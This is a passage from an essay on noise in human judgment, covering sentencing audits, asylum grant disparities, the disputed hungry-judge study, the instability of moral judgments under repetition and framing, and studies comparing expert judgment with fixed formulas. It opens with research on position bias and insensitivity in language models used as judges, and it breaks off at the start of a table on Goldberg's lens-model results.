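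Norman and his co-authors had 21 language models compare pairs of chatbot answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a repeat stability above 0.95 but strongly favoured answers in one position. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased model would choose each position half the time, but Qwen's split was about 69 to 31. A test of repeat stability alone would have missed this bias. Several of the stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost none of it, so it is not a fault of language models in general.

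A machine can also be consistent because it fails to detect relevant differences. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measured how well seven AI judges ignored superficial changes to a text and how well they responded to substantive ones. At a matched level of consistency, they scored 0.945 for ignoring superficial changes and 0.319 for responding to substantive ones. In Hart's terms, they treated like cases alike but often failed to treat different cases differently.

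People's judgments can also be both consistent and biased. Ferreira, Assunção and Seruti (2023), in *When Cognitive Reflection Leads to Less Overall but More Systematic Judgment Bias*, gave 80 participants six problems about the probability that a person belonged to one of two groups. Those who did better on a test of reflective thinking made smaller errors, but their errors leaned more in one direction. The noisier participants' errors partly cancelled out across problems. Such cancelling doesn't help defendants, because one prisoner's early release doesn't make up for another's extra year.

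### Three assumptions

The break-even point of 10 months depends on squaring the errors. The judges in the example are off by 8 months on average, so if every month of error counted equally, a machine would have to come within 8 months of the fair sentence to beat them. To come closer than a human judge in most cases, it would have to be within about 7 months. The economist John Kay objects in his *Book Review* (2021) that the average judgment minimises error only because of the book's choice to define error by squares.

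The equation also treats harshness and leniency as equally bad. Prospect's reviewer points out that the book itself admits that errors in opposite directions are rarely equally bad. A lift maker who underestimates a lift's maximum load wastes money, while one who overestimates it may kill people. Many would say that an undeserved month in prison is worse than a month wrongly let off. Suppose squared errors on the harsh side count three times as much. The scattered judges then score 200, a machine that always gives 36 scores 432, and one that always gives 12 scores 144. The two machines are equally biased, but the harsh one is now much worse than the judges and the lenient one is better.

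The third assumption, that there is a right answer, is the most problematic for ethics. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein write that the equation "does not apply to evaluative judgments", because the idea of error requires a true value. Prospect's reviewer replies that sentencing, one of their main examples, looks like that kind of judgment. Kay agrees that no prison term is the correct one. Sentences serve deterrence, retribution, reform and public protection, and judges can legitimately weigh these differently.

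### If there is no single right answer

A milder possibility is that several answers are acceptable. The book says that professional judgments call for "bounded disagreement", in which people may differ only within limits. Suppose any sentence from 20 to 28 months is fair, and only the distance outside that range counts as error. Judges who average 24 months with a standard deviation of 10 will still miss the range 69% of the time, but their mean squared error falls from 100 to about 50. A machine beats them if it stays within 7 months of the range, so it can go up to about 35 months instead of 34. However, it has no advantage in accuracy over judges who already keep within the range. Someone who got 28 months when another got 20 would then have the complaint Marmor discussed, of unequal treatment without a wrong sentence.

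If there is no right answer, bias and error have no meaning, but scatter can still be measured. Two judges drawn at random from the original group would differ by about 11 months on the same burglar, whatever he deserves. The argument for the machine then rests on fairness. Sentences would no longer depend on which judge hears the case, though they would be no closer to correct. How much this consistency is worth depends on whether equal treatment matters in itself, which Westen denied.

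The case for the machine also depends on which scatter is unwanted. Kahneman is thinking of organisations that want their members to judge consistently. If Adams and Brown differ because one cares more about deterrence and the other about reform, Kay would call their disagreement legitimate, and a machine that ended it would impose one set of values on everyone. Occasion noise is harder to defend, because a judge's considered view of punishment does not change when he is hungry. Even Kay says it would be intolerable for judges to be harsher before lunch, though he doubts the well-known study that reported they were. So if moral questions have no single answer, the case for the machine is strongest where it reduces occasion noise, which is the smaller part of pattern noise according to the book.

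## How much courts vary on like cases

A noise audit, in which many judges decide the same case, is the most direct test of premise 2, that people often fail to treat like cases alike. Because the case is identical for every judge, differences between defendants can't explain any differences in the sentences.

In 1974 the federal trial judges of Connecticut, New York and Vermont ran an early test of their own consistency. Fifty of them each sentenced up to thirty defendants on paper, about as many as they normally sentenced in half a year. *The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) reported the results. The first twenty files were real probation officers' reports with names and places changed, and the organisers had looked for cases that judges would not find unusual. Federal sentencing guidelines did not yet exist. Four of the twenty cases illustrate the spread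 in sentences.

| Case | Harshest sentence | Middle sentence | Mildest sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion | 20 years, $65,000 fine | 10 years, $50,000 fine | 3 years |
| Bank robbery | 18 years, $5,000 fine | 10 years | 5 years |
| Theft from interstate commerce | 7½ years | 3 years | 4 years' probation |
| Illegal entry | 3 years | 3 months, then 21 months' unsupervised probation | suspended if the defendant left the country |

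The disagreement extended beyond a few eccentric judges. In both the extortion and the bank robbery, at least six judges gave 15 years or more and at least six others gave 5 years or less. The judges disagreed about whether to send the defendant to prison in 16 of the 20 cases, and in 12 even if we ignore the five harshest and five mildest sentences in each case. Parole would have narrowed some of the differences in sentence length, but it would not have removed the difference between prison and probation. The extortionist, for example, could have applied for parole after one year under the mildest sentence and after six years and eight months under the harshest.

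### Whether the judges meant it

The judges knew that nobody would serve these sentences, which could have made them less careful. Partridge and Eldridge took this problem seriously, partly because a few of the sentences were unlawful, which suggests that some judges had been careless. They worried less that the judges had never met the defendants. A defendant who made a good impression might get a lower sentence from everyone, but there was no reason to expect that meeting him would bring the harsh and mild judges closer together. To check for carelessness, they looked separately at eight familiar kinds of offence and at the 32 judges with more than five years on the bench, who could draw on their own practice. Those judges disagreed about as widely as the whole group.

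Later audits mostly used short descriptions of invented crimes, and the same doubt applies to them. Andrzej Uhl, a criminologist at Cambridge, calls the answers "cheap talk", because a judge's answer has no consequences for himself or for a defendant. If a busy judge skims the description, a researcher may mistake his inattention for disagreement. A short description also leaves each judge to imagine the missing facts, so two judges may in effect be sentencing different people.

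Uhl and Pickett (2025), in *Noise in judicial decision-making*, avoided these problems by using an exam for early-career judges in Poland. Each of 232 candidates had six and a half hours to read the same court file of over 100 pages, sentence the defendant and justify the sentence at length. The result affected their careers, so they had a strong reason to read carefully. They were also at similar career stages, so seniority could not explain much of the variation in their sentences.

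According to the Cambridge Institute of Criminology, 54% of the candidates chose a suspended prison sentence, 30% community service, 9% immediate prison and 5% a fine. Two candidates picked at random would therefore have chosen different kinds of punishment about 61% of the time. Those who chose the same kind often disagreed about the amount. Some fines were many times larger than others, and prison terms ran from a few months to several years.

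The exam candidates were writing for examiners, not sentencing real defendants, which probably pushed them towards safe, conventional answers and so narrowed the spread. They were also beginners, though Partridge and Eldridge found no sign that experience brings judges closer together. Real Polish sentences vary too. *A failed attempt to radically reduce inter-court sentencing disparities by legislation* compares files on drug possession and drunk driving from courts in 13 cities, and reports significant differences even between courts in the same city. Those courts were sentencing different defendants, so the exam is better evidence of noise.

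### The asylum lottery

Audits cover few cases, and for the rest researchers have to rely on courts that assign cases at random. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) analysed 140,000 decisions by 225 American immigration judges. A clerk assigns the applications randomly, so judges in the same court who hear many applicants from one country should get a similar mix of strong and weak claims.

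In the Miami court, Colombian applicants had a 5% chance of asylum with one judge and an 88% chance with another in the same building. If these two judges received similar claims, at least 83 in every 100 applicants would have got a different answer from the other judge. This pair was the extreme, but half the Miami judges had grant rates for Colombians more than 50% above or below the court's average. Grant rates also varied among the asylum officers who consider many claims before they reach a court. In one regional office, officers' grant rates for Chinese applicants ranged from zero to 68%.

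The applicant's chances also varied with the quality of her lawyer and with the judge's gender and previous career. The lawyer's effect is not necessarily noise, since better lawyers may prepare better claims. It is much harder to see why an applicant's right to asylum should depend on the judge's previous career. TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality*, a separate analysis of official asylum records, concludes that the judge's identity often matters more than the facts of the case.

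These differences between judges are not automatically a reason to use a machine instead. Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues recommended better training and stronger appeals, and did not want quotas on how often a judge grants asylum. Stephen Legomsky, an immigration lawyer, cautioned against drastic remedies in a response to the study that appears in Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*.

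### Strict judges are not always strict

Grant rates can also hide disagreement. Two judges who each grant half of their applications might agree about every applicant or about none. We need to see them decide the same cases to find out.

Partridge and Eldridge ranked the judges in 13 of their cases, from 1 for the harshest sentence to 50 for the mildest, and averaged each judge's ranks. Of the 50 judges, 29 had averages within three places of the middle, but 26 of those 29 were among the ten harshest in at least one case and among the ten mildest in another. One judge with an average close to the middle gave the second-harshest sentence in one case and the mildest in another. Only two judges were consistently severe and one consistently lenient, so removing those three would hardly have reduced the disagreement.

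Henrik Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026), found something similar in appeal courts, where several judges vote on the same case. Economists who study the effects of prison often assume that if one judge is stricter than another overall, she is at least as strict in every case. Sigstad tested this assumption using votes for and against the prosecution. Two São Paulo judges, Castro and Coelho, decided 59 cases together. They agreed in 49, while Coelho was stricter in eight and Castro in two.

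Coelho is the stricter judge overall, which is level noise. But a difference in level cannot explain the two cases in which Castro was stricter. If the judges had ranked the cases in the same order and differed only in how strong a case had to be before they sided with the prosecution, Coelho would have voted against every defendant Castro voted against. So the two must have ranked some cases differently, which is pattern noise. This difference may not be stable, because each judge voted only once on each case and one of them may have had an odd day. The same is true of the sentences in the 1974 audit.

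Sigstad found at least one reversal of this kind in 35% of divided cases at the São Paulo Appeal Court, 49% at Brazil's Superior Court and 42% at the US Supreme Court. The Supreme Court has nine judges and the Brazilian panels five, so it has more pairs of judges in which a reversal can occur. To apply these rates to judges who sit alone, he has to assume that sitting together reduces reversals and ordinary disagreements by the same proportion.

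A judge's reputation is still informative. The strictest judge on a panel voted for the defendant while the most lenient voted against in only 4.3% of cases in São Paulo, 2.6% at the Superior Court and 1.1% at the US Supreme Court. In Sigstad's São Paulo data, judges who are strict about one type of crime also tend to be strict about others. There may be exceptions, such as the example in his summary for general readers, BI Norwegian Business School's *Are strict judges always strict?*, of a judge who is tough on drugs but lenient towards white-collar crime. But the reversals must depend at least partly on finer details of the cases than the type of crime, or on chance.

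Some pattern noise may come from prejudice. *Do Judges Vary in Their Treatment of Race?*, by Abrams, Bertrand and Mullainathan, compares how judges in Cook County, Illinois, treated Black and white felony defendants. Because cases were randomly assigned, any racial gap in sentencing would be about the same for every judge if it came only from differences between the cases. The gap varied between judges by a statistically significant amount. This variation would count as noise in an audit of the whole court, but defendants before a particular judge could face a bias that never averages out.

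### The hungry judges

Occasion noise is harder to study because courts seldom give a judge the same case twice. Researchers instead test whether rulings vary with circumstances that change from hour to hour or day to day and should make no difference. The best-known study of this kind is *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions* (2011), by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso.

Danziger and his colleagues studied 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges on prisoners' requests for early release. The judges heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, spending about six minutes on each, and two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of each session and almost none at the end. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision, which is to refuse. In support, they reported that favourable rulings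 took 7.4 minutes, compared with 5.2 for refusals, and that the written decisions were nearly twice as long. The decline remained after the researchers accounted for the offence, earlier prison terms, time served and whether the prisoner had a rehabilitation programme.

Danziger and his colleagues' explanation assumes that weak requests were no more likely than strong ones to come late in a session. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard, who interviewed people involved in the hearings, challenged this assumption, as Chatziathanasiou (2022) recounts in *Beware the Lure of Narratives*. The judges tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers usually came last. These prisoners accounted for about a third of the cases and won 15% of the time, compared with 35% for those with lawyers. A lawyer with several clients might also present the strongest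 case first. Danziger and his colleagues replied that the decline persisted after they allowed for legal representation, but they did not report whether it had become smaller.

Representation can't fully explain the fall in the success rate. Even if every prisoner without a lawyer came at the end, the rate would fall only from 35% to 15%, much less than the observed fall from 65% to almost nothing.

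Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, showed how time limits on sessions could produce much of the remaining effect. He simulated a judge who never gets hungry and always gives the right verdict. She hears 10,000 cases in random order, in sessions of one hour. As in the real data, 36% of cases succeed, and successful cases take longer on average. Before starting a case, she can tell roughly how long it will take, perhaps from the thickness of the file. If it won't fit into the time left, she takes her break and hears it first in the next session.

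Suppose a judge has five minutes left before lunch and starts only cases she can finish. About 12% of the deserving cases are short enough, and 46% of the undeserving ones. So only about 13% of the cases she can still finish deserve to succeed, compared with 36% overall. The share of cases that succeed falls towards the end of the session and jumps after the break, when she hears the longer cases she put off. Someone looking only at the order of her rulings might attribute the jump to a better mood after lunch.

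Glöckner also found a problem in the original analysis, which left out the last 5% of cases in each session. If a judge can't foresee how long a case will take and stops once she has run over time, the case that takes her over is more likely to be a long, successful one. Leaving it out makes her look harsher at the end of the session. In his simulation of judges without foresight, this helped create a drop of about 15 percentage points in the success rate.

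He thought his account could explain only part of the drop, 15 to 45 of the roughly 65 percentage points. His simulated sessions also began with a success rate of about 45%, not 65%. Postponing cases probably doesn't explain the high rate at the start of the day, because the judge would have had to leave those cases to another day and often another panel. He couldn't settle the matter with the original records, because the people who had given Danziger and his colleagues access would not let them share the data.

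The size of the effect is another reason for doubt. Glöckner puts it at almost two standard deviations. The psychologist Daniel Lakens argued that if hunger affected everyone this much, society would fall into minor chaos every day before lunch. Mental fatigue supposedly causes the effect, but when 23 laboratories tested 2,142 people for such fatigue, they found a difference of 0.04 standard deviations, which was indistinguishable from zero.

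Chatziathanasiou concludes from this evidence that there is no hungry-judge effect, while Glöckner allows that a small one may exist. The study cannot separate the effect of hunger from the effects of case order and time management, so it is poor evidence that judges become harsher before lunch, but it doesn't rule that out.

### Football, heat and fasting

Chen and Loecher (2025), in *Mood and the malleability of moral reasoning*, examined 1.5 million American decisions over three decades and found much smaller effects. Immigration judges granted 1.4 percentage points more asylum petitions on the day after their city's football team won than on the day after it lost. After a win, federal trial judges imposed prison sentences 0.6 percentage points less often, though their probation sentences were 5% longer. Bad weather had the opposite effect of a win.

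Among the federal trial judges, the football effect appeared only in those born in the state where they now lived. This suggests that the judges' own feelings were responsible. Lawyers might also argue worse when a defeat puts them in a bad mood, but that should have affected cases before the other judges as well. In the asylum courts, most of the effect fell on applicants without lawyers.

Claims about heat have held up less well. In 2019 Anthony Heyes and Soodeh Saberian reported that American immigration judges granted asylum less often on warmer days. Holger Spamann corrected errors in the study, enlarged the sample and strongly challenged the conclusion. Heyes and Saberian accepted many of his corrections but maintained that their results were essentially unchanged. Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute and sided with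 Spamann. He thought the only viable explanation for the combined evidence was that researchers or journals had selected the striking results. The same worry applies to any study of moods and verdicts, because there are many irrelevant factors to test and a surprising result is easier to publish than a null one.

Contrary to the hungry-judge story, a 2023 study by Mehmood and colleagues found that each extra hour of Ramadan fasting raised the acquittal rate among Muslim judges in Pakistan and India by about 10%. Wu (2026), in *A Computational and Robustness Reproduction*, obtained the same main result from the original data and code. The result held when he changed the control variables for the Pakistani judges, and he considers it robust overall.

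Fasting hours change with the calendar, so other events in the same month could affect many verdicts at once. In one of his checks, Wu allowed for this by grouping cases by month, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Even if the effect is real, we can't attribute the leniency to hunger, because Ramadan also brings prayer and thoughts of mercy.

### A bad argument for artificial intelligence

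Chatziathanasiou wrote about the hungry judges because they had become a standard answer to complaints about biased software. If hunger makes judges keep people in prison, almost any program looks like an improvement. The economist Jennifer Doleac, for example, mentioned the hungry judges when she argued that critics of algorithms forget how biased people are.

Chatziathanasiou objects that the story can lead to the wrong remedy. If Israel had handed early-release decisions to an algorithm because of the 2011 study, but the decline came from the order of the cases, the change would have introduced new risks without fixing an existing problem. He also thinks exaggerating judges' faults damages the trust courts need to remain independent. Far-right politicians in Germany have already used the study to demand harsher sentences and a "diet" for judges, meaning less money. He does not deny that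 judges can be biased or that software can help them.

The argument for a consistent machine doesn't depend on the evidence about hungry judges. The gap between the two Miami judges was about sixty times the effect of football on asylum decisions, and even the less extreme differences between judges are large. But Kay's objection that some disagreement over punishment is legitimate can apply to differences between judges, though not to the effects of lunch or football. A Polish candidate who chose community service and one who chose a suspended prison sentence might both have had good reasons. That is harder to say of two Miami judges who apply the same legal test to similar applicants and grant asylum to 5% and 88% of them.

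Occasion noise could still be large in total even though the football effect is small. A judge's mood also depends on sleep, illness, family quarrels and many other things that courts don't record. These influences may push different judges in different directions on the same day, in which case they would change many individual verdicts but cancel out in the court's average.

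## How stable people's moral judgments are

Psychologists can ask the same person the same question repeatedly, which most courts cannot do. Their experiments test repeat stability directly, and so test premise 2 (that people often fail to treat like cases alike) in settings outside the law. Many use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people only by sacrificing another. In the best-known one, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander can flip a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one.

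### The same dilemma a week later

Helzer and colleagues asked people whether the sacrifice was appropriate in five such dilemmas, then asked some of them again at least eight days later. People's average answers in the two sessions correlated at 0.66, which the researchers took as a sign of high consistency. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) thought philosophers could learn too little from a correlation alone, and looked at how often people changed their answers.

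A group of 288 people, nearly all British, rated six dilemmas from 1 (the agent definitely should do it) to 7 (definitely should not). Six to eight days later they rated the same dilemmas, with the characters' names changed to make the stories harder to recognise. The average correlation was again 0.66. However, 49% of the ratings had changed, by nearly two points on average, and 14% had crossed the middle of the scale, from saying the agent should do it to saying the agent should not, or the reverse. Another 11% moved onto or off the neutral midpoint, so about a quarter of the verdicts changed.

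The correlation can be misleading. In the Transplant dilemma, only 30% of ratings changed and 8% crossed the midpoint, the lowest figures of the six dilemmas, yet its correlation of 0.61 was below average. The Baby dilemma had the highest correlation, 0.74, although 51% of its ratings changed. A correlation measures whether people keep their positions relative to one another, so it shows little about stability if nearly everyone gives the same answer. It also can't be used in the formula for the ceiling on a judge's accuracy, because that formula concerns how one judge's verdicts vary across cases.

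A little over half of the participants reversed at least one verdict, but few reversed more than two. If the same act in the same circumstances can't be both right and wrong, one verdict in each reversed pair was mistaken, so at least 7% of all the verdicts were wrong.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong tested several explanations for the changes in people's ratings, but none held up. Unusual difficulty was an unlikely cause, since judgments about sacrificial dilemmas did not stand out from other moral judgments, which had produced correlations from 0.44 to 0.82 in earlier tests. Growing confidence also fit poorly, because ratings did not become more extreme overall the second time, and extra confidence wouldn't move anyone's rating across the midpoint.

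People might also have changed their minds for good reasons. To check, the researchers brought 241 participants back for a third session. A reasoned change should usually last, but people who had reversed a verdict between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing one again. Tests of open-minded and reflective thinking predicted reversals weakly or not at all. Participants who said that thought or discussion had changed their minds accounted for less than a fifth of the reversals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that this evidence is not conclusive, because people often don't know why their judgments change. They also could not rule out that some participants took invented dilemmas less seriously than they would real ones.

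### Who gets the kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, repeatedly asked participants the same questions about which of two patients should get the only available kidney. In the larger of two studies, six pairs of patients came up twice in each of ten sessions over two weeks, with the patients and their details in shuffled order. The results come from the 52 people who answered at least half of the questions.

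When one patient was clearly the stronger candidate, people chose the patient they picked more often at least 99% of the time. In three pairs that divided the participants, they did so 86% to 88% of the time. Someone who decided by coin toss would do so about 59% of the time over twenty choices. Only five of the 52 people chose the same patient every time in each of the six pairs.

In one of the divisive pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no elderly dependants and had waited three. The choices split 53% to 47%, so two participants picked at random would agree about half the time. Judging by the published stability scores, one participant asked twice would make the same choice about 80% of the time. Most of the variation in choices on this pair therefore came from lasting differences between people.

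In a broader comparison, Boerstler and colleagues found a smaller gap between people's agreement with themselves and with each other. They fitted statistical models to people's choices and used them to predict decisions for every possible pair of patients. Models of one person's choices in two sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of two different people agreed on 73%. The models were imprecise, though, since even those fitted to a perfectly consistent rule agreed only 89% of the time.

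People took longer over the choices that departed from their usual one, so haste does not seem to explain the changes. Choices were least stable when the two patients were nearly equal by the chooser's apparent priorities. Perhaps people were indifferent in those cases, in which case choosing A one day and B the next needn't be an error. Boerstler and colleagues reply that the patients are not indifferent. The patient who loses may have no complaint about the choice itself but can still object that it depended on the day.

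### Learning and wavering

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study of 404 people, who on average changed their answers to repeated pairs 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also estimated which facts about the patients each person relied on in each session.

Some participants came to rely more heavily on the one fact that mattered most to them. Their later choices are the better guide to their values if they were working out what they cared about, but their earlier choices are better if they had grown tired and were looking for a shortcut. Others used many facts throughout and kept changing how much weight they gave each. Their views may still have been forming, or they may have been answering partly at random. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why someone changed, so they also need to ask people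 for their reasons.

This matters because a simple measure of stability penalises learning. Suppose an official sees Joseph's file ten times in a year without recognising it. She refuses to waive his debt the first five times. A colleague then persuades her that people who have spent the money on rent shouldn't have to pay for the office's mistake, and she waives it the next five times. On Boerstler's measure her stability is 50%, the lowest possible score, while an official who ignored the colleague's argument and refused all ten times would score 100%. But she changed her mind only once, for a reason she can state, whereas an official who tossed a coin each time would switch four or five times.

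Moral judgments can be stable because people don't listen to objections. Luttrell and Togans (2020) note in *The Stability of Moralized Attitudes Over Time* that attitudes people regard as moral tend to hold up when someone challenges them directly. Whether this resistance is a strength depends on how good the challenge was.

A fair test would therefore look at the pattern of changes as well as their number. A change is more likely to be learning if it lasts and if the official can give a reason for it that she also applies to other claimants. These signs can mislead, since a tired person's shortcut may also last and people are good at inventing reasons. Even when she has learned, she treats claimants unequally, because those she refused in spring were no different from those she excused in autumn. She can reduce this inequality by reopening the old files, whereas sticking to a decision she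 now thinks wrong would add to the errors.

### Bad smells and bitter drinks

Passing emotions are a plausible cause when people's moral judgments change without reason. In 2008 Simone Schnall and her colleagues reported that people judged wrongdoing more harshly after the experimenters released a foul-smelling novelty spray. They reported similar effects from a filthy desk, a disgusting memory and a repellent film scene, but only in people who pay close attention to their own bodies. Amusement seemed to have the opposite effect. In a 2006 experiment by Piercarlo Valdesolo and David DeSteno, people who had watched a comedy clip were more willing to approve of pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley than people who had watched a documentary.

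Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished experiments on disgust. On average, disgust made judgments harsher by 0.11 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile of severity. The effect was 0.17 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, and small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the published literature. When they used a standard statistical method to fill in the missing studies, the published effect fell to −0.01.

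*Reexamining the effect of gustatory disgust on moral judgment*, by Ghelfi, Christopherson and colleagues, reports eleven repetitions of a 2011 experiment, with 1,137 participants in all. People who drank a bitter herbal tonic found it disgusting but judged misdeeds no more harshly than people who had enjoyed a sweet fruit punch. The average wrongness rating, from 0 to 100, was 70.7 after the tonic, 68.9 after water and 71.3 after the punch. In the original experiment, which had 57 participants, those who drank the tonic judged six misdeeds more harshly than those who drank water or punch, by more than a full standard deviation. That result was part of the reason taste and smell had looked like the most powerful sources of disgust.

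The evidence for a link with lasting temperament is stronger. Donner, Azaad and colleagues (2023), in *Specificity Versus Generality*, combined data from 72,443 people and found a correlation of 0.23 between how easily someone is disgusted in general and how severely they judge. That accounts for about 5% of the variation in severity, and disgust may not be the cause. Landy and Goodwin point out, for example, that political conservatism might make people both more easily disgusted and more punitive. In any case, a lasting temperament would make some people harsher than others without making any one person's judgments vary from day to day.

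The claim that a bad smell can noticeably change someone's moral verdict now has little support. The research on disgust doesn't show that mood never matters, since football results had a small effect on American judges. It also leaves open whether amusement makes people more permissive, as Nina Strohminger and her colleagues also found in 2011.

### Order and wording

The order and wording of questions have larger effects, even on specialists. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Professional Philosophers' Susceptibility to Order Effects and Framing Effects*, tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Participants rated flipping the switch from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad). The average rating was 3.2 when this case came first and 4.2 when it came right after a case of pushing a man into the trolley's path or dropping him through a trapdoor.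 The philosophers' ratings shifted about as much as those of the other academics.

Another question concerned a disease expected to kill 800 people. One programme would save 200 for certain, and another had a one-in-four chance of saving everyone but would otherwise save nobody. On this and a similar question, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble when the wording gave the number who would die, and 32% did when it gave the number who would be saved. The effects were no smaller among philosophers who said they were experts on these problems or already had stable opinions about them. A compulsory 15-second pause, with advice to consider other ways of describing the case, did not reduce them either.

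Some of the order effect may come from people trying to be consistent. When the switch case came second, 45% of participants gave it the same rating as pushing the man, compared with 24% when it came first. Matching the second verdict to the first may make the two more coherent, but the second then depends on which case came first.

Order effects might also be a form of learning, if the first case draws attention to something people would have missed in the second. Researchers can check this by asking about a general principle after everyone has seen the same cases in different orders. In an earlier study, Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked whether killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. Among philosophers, 62% said it was after seeing the cases in one order, compared with 46% after seeing them in another. In the 2015 study, the order made no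 clear difference to their answers.

Most framing experiments show each wording to a different group, so they reveal only the net change. Since 79% of philosophers chose the gamble under one wording and 32% under the other, at least 47% would have answered differently had they seen the other wording. If the wording pushed some philosophers in the opposite direction, the figure could be as high as 89%. In *Moral framing effects within subjects*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) therefore tested four types of framing effect within the same people and concluded that the results strengthen the evidence against the reliability of some moral judgments. *Moral preference reversals* (2024), published in *Cognition*, found that the same people's moral judgments can reverse completely when researchers elicit them with a different task.

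### Is that enough to make them unreliable?

Beginning in 2008, Sinnott-Armstrong argued that framing effects undermine moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs people hold without inferring them from other beliefs. He claimed that intuitions are unreliable in the many circumstances where they are subject to framing effects, and that we ought to know this. He concluded that in those circumstances we aren't justified in trusting an intuition without an independent argument for it.

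Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replied that reliability depends on how likely the framing is to change the verdict. In one experiment she discussed, a man selling his car lies to the buyer about a defect. 88% of people thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger when the version with a stranger came first, and 66% did when the version with a friend came first. From this 22-point difference, she estimated that 78% of people would have given the same verdict in either order. Her average across the studies that found an effect was about 80%. She argued that a 20% chance of being swayed is far below the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had given as an example of unreliability.

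Demaree-Cotton's figure of 80% is probably too high, because it assumes that framing pushes everyone in the same direction. Sigstad found that a similar assumption often fails for judges. Demaree-Cotton also leaves out questions like the one about the disease, because she says they ask for a choice and not a moral evaluation. Outside the laboratory, several influences may act at once. If three independent influences each had a 20% chance of changing a verdict, only about half of verdicts would stay the same. She raises this problem herself, but she knew of no research on how such influences combine.

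A verdict that depends on wording can still be right. If a yes-or-no question has one right answer, a person whose answer changes with the wording is right under one version and wrong under the other. A 20% chance of being swayed by wording therefore produces an average error rate of 10%.

The two philosophers disagree about how much error is compatible with a justified belief. Neither gives an exact limit, but Premise 2 doesn't depend on one. If the wording of a letter would change the decision for one claimant in five, the office would often treat like cases differently, even if each official was justified in trusting her own judgment.

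Demaree-Cotton also suspects that the experiments exaggerate the problem, because they use strange dilemmas on which few people have firm views. Research on non-moral questions suggests that framing matters less when people hold strong attitudes. The kidney studies fit this pattern, since people hardly ever changed their minds about the clear cases. Replacing people with a perfectly consistent machine would then improve stability mostly in close cases, where it is also hardest to tell whether the machine's answer is right.

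## When a fixed formula judges better than an expert

Psychologists have compared experts with fixed formulas since the 1920s, mostly on questions where later events showed who was right.

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the early comparisons in *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). In what he called clinical judgment, an expert thinks over the facts of a case and reaches a conclusion. In mechanical judgment, a fixed procedure such as an equation or a table turns the facts into a conclusion, with no discretion in the individual case. Either method can use any kind of fact. For example, a formula can count a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn as a 1, and an expert can consider a test score.

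The sociologist Ernest Burgess provided an early comparison in his study of men on parole in Illinois. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, recounts that Burgess listed 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and work history, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. Only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. This crude count was at least as good as the prison psychiatrists at identifying the men who would fail, and the psychiatrists also left many cases undecided.

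In a 1943 study, counsellors and an equation each predicted the grades of new university students. The equation used only an aptitude test score and school grades. The counsellors had these plus further tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. Grove and Meehl (1996) report in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that the counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men. The extra facts that only a person could use, the U of *Man and machine*, gave them no advantage.

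Meehl found about 20 such studies, and many more followed. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and behaviour. Mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were clearly better in 33% to 47% of studies and clearly worse in 6% to 16%. This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience, and experts did relatively worse when the evidence included a clinical interview.

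In an earlier count, Grove and Meehl defined a clear win as a gap at least as large as that between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula won clearly in 64 studies, the expert won clearly in 8, and neither did in the other 64. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common. The formula often only tied, but in most studies it tied with experts who had more information. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and three colleagues found a larger gap in hiring, and the same pattern in university admissions. Mechanical predictions of job performance correlated with actual performance at 0.44, compared with 0.28 for experts who weighed the same kind of evidence in their heads.

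### A formula that copies the expert

Many of those formulas came from records of past outcomes. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, wanted a method for questions where no such records exist. He reasoned that an expert may have a sound way of weighing the facts but apply it inconsistently because of boredom, fatigue or illness. A formula fitted to the expert's own past judgments might weigh the facts the same way every time.

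Goldberg tested the idea on 29 clinical psychologists. Each had rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, using only the 11 scores from a personality questionnaire. The patients' diagnoses, psychotic or neurotic, were on file. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the 11 weights that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings, without looking at the diagnoses. The model's rating of a patient was the weighted sum of the patient's scores. He then checked the psychologists' ratings and the models' ratings against the diagnoses.

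To explain the results, he used the lens model, a standard way of splitting a judge's accuracy into parts. The table shows these parts for the typical psychologist and for a composite that averages all 29 ratings of each patient.

| | Typical psychologist | Average of all 29 |
|---|---|---|
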